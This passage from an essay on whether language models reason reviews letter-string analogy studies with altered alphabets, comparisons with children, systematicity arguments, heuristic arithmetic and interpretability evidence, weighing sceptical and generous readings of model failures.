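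Researchers can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this bias, which means scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Lewis and Mitchell avoided it by testing people on their letter puzzles. People solved about 75% of the simplest puzzles and 26% of the hardest.

The opposite danger is that anyone can excuse any failure by blaming performance. To guard against this, a researcher should name the obstacle, remove it and check whether the failure disappears, as psychologists did for infants with the puppet shows.

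A similar test with a chimpanzee had the opposite result. Chimpanzees can't speak, but that might be due to their vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone takes this as support for a real difference in competence between chimpanzees and humans. He reaches the same conclusion about nine image-recognition networks that did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same, because none of the constraints he considered could explain the failure.

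### Did a new alphabet add a counting task?

An edit can also change the demands of a task when it is assumed not to. Researchers have argued about this at length over letter-string analogies. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

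In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in training. They shuffled the alphabet so that, for instance, a different letter came after "d". A model that had learned the general idea of "next letter" should be able to use the new order.

Lewis and Mitchell tested this more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and printed the new alphabet in each prompt. Averaged over all alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the simplest problems, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People's scores stayed roughly level as the alphabet became less familiar, while the models' scores fell sharply. On the hardest problems, people and models did poorly with every alphabet.

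Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new alphabet had added a counting task. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position to use an unfamiliar order, and that language models are bad at counting. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of their shuffled-alphabet problems. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, mainly using the code to find the letters' positions. When told not to run code, the same version scored 22.5%.

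This reply passes the test for a good excuse, because the researchers identified the obstacle and most of the failure disappeared when they removed it. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, using distances from −2 to 2. It was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among those values.

Results on a group of problems in Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint support the same conclusion. GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, and it got nine of ten such problems wrong. It ran a program to measure the gap only in the problem it got right. In the other nine, it answered as if there were no gap.

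Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that solving such a problem requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that a letter is the sixth in the list. GPT-4 could say which letter came next in every case they tested, and which came before in at least 97% of cases. They add that the program GPT-4 wrote turned the problem into an ordinary number puzzle, with "5 6 7 8" becoming "5 6 7 9". Webb and colleagues accept this description but note that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 wrote the program without being told to.

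The two checks test different steps, so their results need not conflict. To solve the puzzle, a model must first recognise how the changed letter relates to the original one and then apply the same relation to a new string. GPT-4 could apply a relation that Lewis and Mitchell had named, but it usually couldn't identify the relation between two letters that Webb and colleagues gave it. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets.

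If this reading is right, the dispute is partly about what analogical reasoning includes. Webb and colleagues treat locating letters as preparation for the analogy, while Lewis and Mitchell think that recognising that one letter follows another in a new order is part of what the puzzle tests. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, is closer to Lewis and Mitchell's view. It takes the altered-alphabet failures as a sign of trouble with retrieval, abstraction and "re-representation", which means recasting a problem in new terms. But GPT-4 did recast the problem when it could run programs.

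Programs helped less with some kinds of puzzle than with others. The preprint's error counts imply that GPT-4 solved 64 of the 80 problems that involved extending a sequence, moving to the next or previous letter, or removing a repeated one. It solved only 6 of the 40 that required sorting a sequence or replacing an out-of-place letter.

Many of those errors followed a rule that also fitted the example. In one puzzle, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w". The official rule is to sort the letters by the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. GPT-4 was marked wrong if it applied the swap to the next string. In the published study, 38% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Someone who applies such a rule is reasoning, even though the result doesn't match the answer key.

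### Children on the same puzzles

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, used simpler puzzles with 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Everyone solved the same five types of problem in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols:

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
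| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children made many mistakes in every alphabet, but their scores did not drop when the alphabet was unfamiliar. All four models got worse with each step away from the Latin alphabet. GPT-4o did much better than the children on Latin letters and much worse on symbols, so overall ability can't explain why the children's scores were more stable.

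The researchers also asked the models directly which item came one or two places before or after another. Llama had trouble answering for the symbols, which may explain its low score on the symbol puzzles. GPT-4o answered well for both the Latin and Greek alphabets, although its puzzle score fell by 22 points from Latin to Greek. Claude did about equally well on all three, so not knowing the order can't explain its losses either. But these questions again named the relation, so the models could still have had trouble recognising it in an example.

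The models may also have done worse because the researchers limited their replies to ten tokens, which left no room to work through a problem, while people could think before they answered. The symbol list printed in the paper also has a question mark between two symbols that the answer key treats as neighbours. If the models saw that list, some of their correct answers were marked wrong. The adults' high score suggests that they saw a list that matched the key. The Greek results don't have this problem, so they are more reliable.

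Neither this study nor Lewis and Mitchell's tested models trained to reason at length, and all the models are now old. Some capable models handled new alphabets less reliably than children did, but the results don't measure how well current systems would do.

### An ability can be real and narrow

A drop may remain after researchers have allowed for ordinary mistakes and for any demands the edits added. "The model was not reasoning" could then mean that it did not reason on the items it got wrong, or that it never reasoned, even on the original items. The wrong answers directly show only that something failed on the edited items. To conclude that the model did not reason on the original items, one must also assume that a system that reasons on one version would reason on the other.

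The best argument for this assumption comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". If someone understood only one of these sentences, we would suspect they had learned it as a fixed phrase. On this view, a failure on a close variant casts doubt on success on the original.

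*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) applies this test to a small neural network, built by Lake and Baroni, that learns made-up commands from a few examples. The network could correctly interpret one command of the form "x surround y after z thrice". Given the same examples, it often failed on another command that differed only in the words standing for x, y and z. Greater length or unfamiliar grammar can't explain the failure, because both commands have the same structure.

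The failure is good evidence that the network had not learned a fully general rule. The network may still have learned a rule that covers many combinations of words but misses some. Because the failing command came from a search for failures, we can't use it to estimate how often the network fails. A small specialised network may also behave differently from a large language model.

The results from language models fit a narrow reasoning ability better than no ability at all. The best of the hundred BERT models tested on HANS did not strictly follow the overlap rule, and recent models answered nearly all of the new cue-free inference items correctly. A system that draws some inferences but fails on others of the same kind could produce both results.

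### Between a shortcut and a general method

A model that doesn't use a general method may combine many partial methods rather than rely on shallow cues. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports such a combination in language models that do simple arithmetic. Many of the neurons that mattered most for the answers followed simple heuristics. One neuron might respond when the result lies in a certain range, for example, and another when it ends in a certain digit.

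In an invented example, a model could add 27 and 35 using one group of neurons that favours results from 55 to 64 and another that favours results ending in 2. Only 62 satisfies both. The model doesn't use the school method of carrying a digit from one column to the next, but it also doesn't need to have seen this sum before, because the same groups can help with many others.

Such a model would probably do well on familiar kinds of sums and worse on much larger numbers or in base nine, where the heuristics may not apply. Someone who saw only the drop might conclude that the model had memorised the familiar sums or used a shortcut. Each heuristic resembles a shortcut, since it uses a limited feature of the problem and would often be wrong alone. Together, though, the heuristics use both numbers in the sum, whereas the rule "contradiction if the hypothesis contains a negation" ignores the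 premise.

People use partial methods too. Someone might estimate 27 + 35 as a little over 60 and then add 7 and 5 to get the last digit. We would hardly say this person can't add, but if they could never add larger numbers, we would say their ability was limited. So "reasoning" and "shortcut" are better understood as ends of a range than as the only two possibilities.

### What evidence from inside a model can settle

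Researchers often can't tell from answers alone which method a model used, but they can also examine its internal activity. A common technique is to run the model on two inputs, copy the activity at one location from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. If it does, that location helps to produce the answer.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a three-stage mechanism. Some parts of the model replace the items in a pattern with abstract symbols, others continue the pattern of symbols, and others convert the result back into a particular item. A model that solves a problem this way is not relying only on fixed associations between familiar words.

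*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) checks for the same organisation in letter-string puzzles. In one type, the first letter moves back one place in the alphabet, so "b c d" becomes "a c d". After two solved examples, a Gemma model got the first letter right in only 23.6% of cases, but always got the unchanged third letter right. It may have recognised which letter should change without being able to supply the new one. That would fit Webb and colleagues' view that a model can fail at one step and still grasp the analogy. But copying the last letter is easy, so getting it right is weak evidence that the model understood the pattern. The study did not repeat this check on its Llama and Qwen models.

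Other internal evidence favours the sceptics. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B did worse the more the alphabet differed from the usual one. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of "next" across alphabets and tasks. If the model used one general concept, they expected these representations to become gradually less alike as the alphabet became more shuffled, but found no such pattern. They concluded that the lack of an abstract concept makes it harder for the model to generalise. They acknowledge that the pattern may be missing because the tasks differed in other ways. For instance, only some of the prompts included an alphabet.

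Internal measures can also reveal knowledge that a model's answers don't show. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions about those sentences as its performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found that models did better on a measure of their internal activity than on tasks. Training them to follow instructions improved their task performance but hardly changed the internal measure. A low task score can therefore understate what a model has learned. But models don't always use the information that researchers can extract from them, so a high internal score doesn't prove that a model can apply what it has learned.

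The most useful experiment would compare the model's internal activity before and after an edit. If the model starts the same computation on both versions but fails at one step on the edited one, the drop is a case of brittle generalisation. If it solved the original without using the premise, the original score came from a shortcut. This evidence could distinguish between models that give the same answers. It could not settle whether a collection of heuristics counts as reasoning, because that depends on how general a method must be to count.

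### What the two sides want to avoid

Lewis and Mitchell's version of the sceptical position allows for most of these complications. They accept that models may have some capacity for abstract reasoning, but conclude that they often lack general, robust reasoning and rely on narrow procedures instead. For many purposes this is the conclusion that matters, because people who rely on a model need to know whether it will handle unfamiliar cases, and an ability that appears only in the right layout or with the right tool gives them limited assurance. The sceptics can therefore drop the claim that a model never reasons and still object to calling it a reasoner on the basis of a benchmark score.

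Bowman, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), warns of the opposite error, exaggerating how badly language systems fail. He worries that researchers who react against hype make misleading claims about the limits of the best systems, for instance by citing failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. This damages their credibility when they warn about present harms and makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. The risk of misapplying old results is considerable for the studies discussed here, since much of the evidence about letter strings comes from the older models GPT-3 and GPT-4.

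*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that researchers apply the competence–performance distinction unevenly. A student can pass by cheating without knowing the subject, or know the subject and fail because of anxiety. Psychologists consider both possibilities when they study people, but language model researchers almost always use the distinction to discount successes. The default that Geirhos and colleagues recommend also discounts successes, because it withholds credit for a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result. A matching rule for failures would be not to deny an ability if an added demand explains the drop.

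*Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, treats both errors as real risks. It contrasts anthropomorphism, reading human traits into a model too readily, with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human. Overestimating a model is the worse error for someone about to let it work unsupervised, but underestimating it is worse for someone judging how it could be misused.

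### Are predictive cues real information?

On a third view, understanding and cheating are not the only options. *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (Buckner, 2020) discusses inputs that cause neural networks to make errors that seem bizarre to people. Research suggests that the networks may be detecting features that are useful for prediction but make no sense to us. If so, a network that relies on them is responding to something real in the data. Buckner asks whether such features are worth scientific study or are only by-products of how the networks process their input.

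A pattern that people don't use can still be a sound basis for prediction, so it would be a mistake to call it "spurious" or a shallow cue for that reason alone. Suppose a network predicts a disease from a pattern in scans that no doctor can see. If the prediction holds up in other hospitals and with other machines, the pattern may be a real sign of the disease. If the pattern only identifies the machine used for the sickest patients, the prediction will fail where hospitals use their machines differently. A researcher can therefore test such a pattern on data produced under different conditions, without first deciding whether it looks sensible to people.

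The cues in SNLI also carry real information, in this case about how crowdworkers write. They would be valid evidence for detecting which instruction a worker had followed, but they are shortcuts when the task is to decide what follows from a premise.
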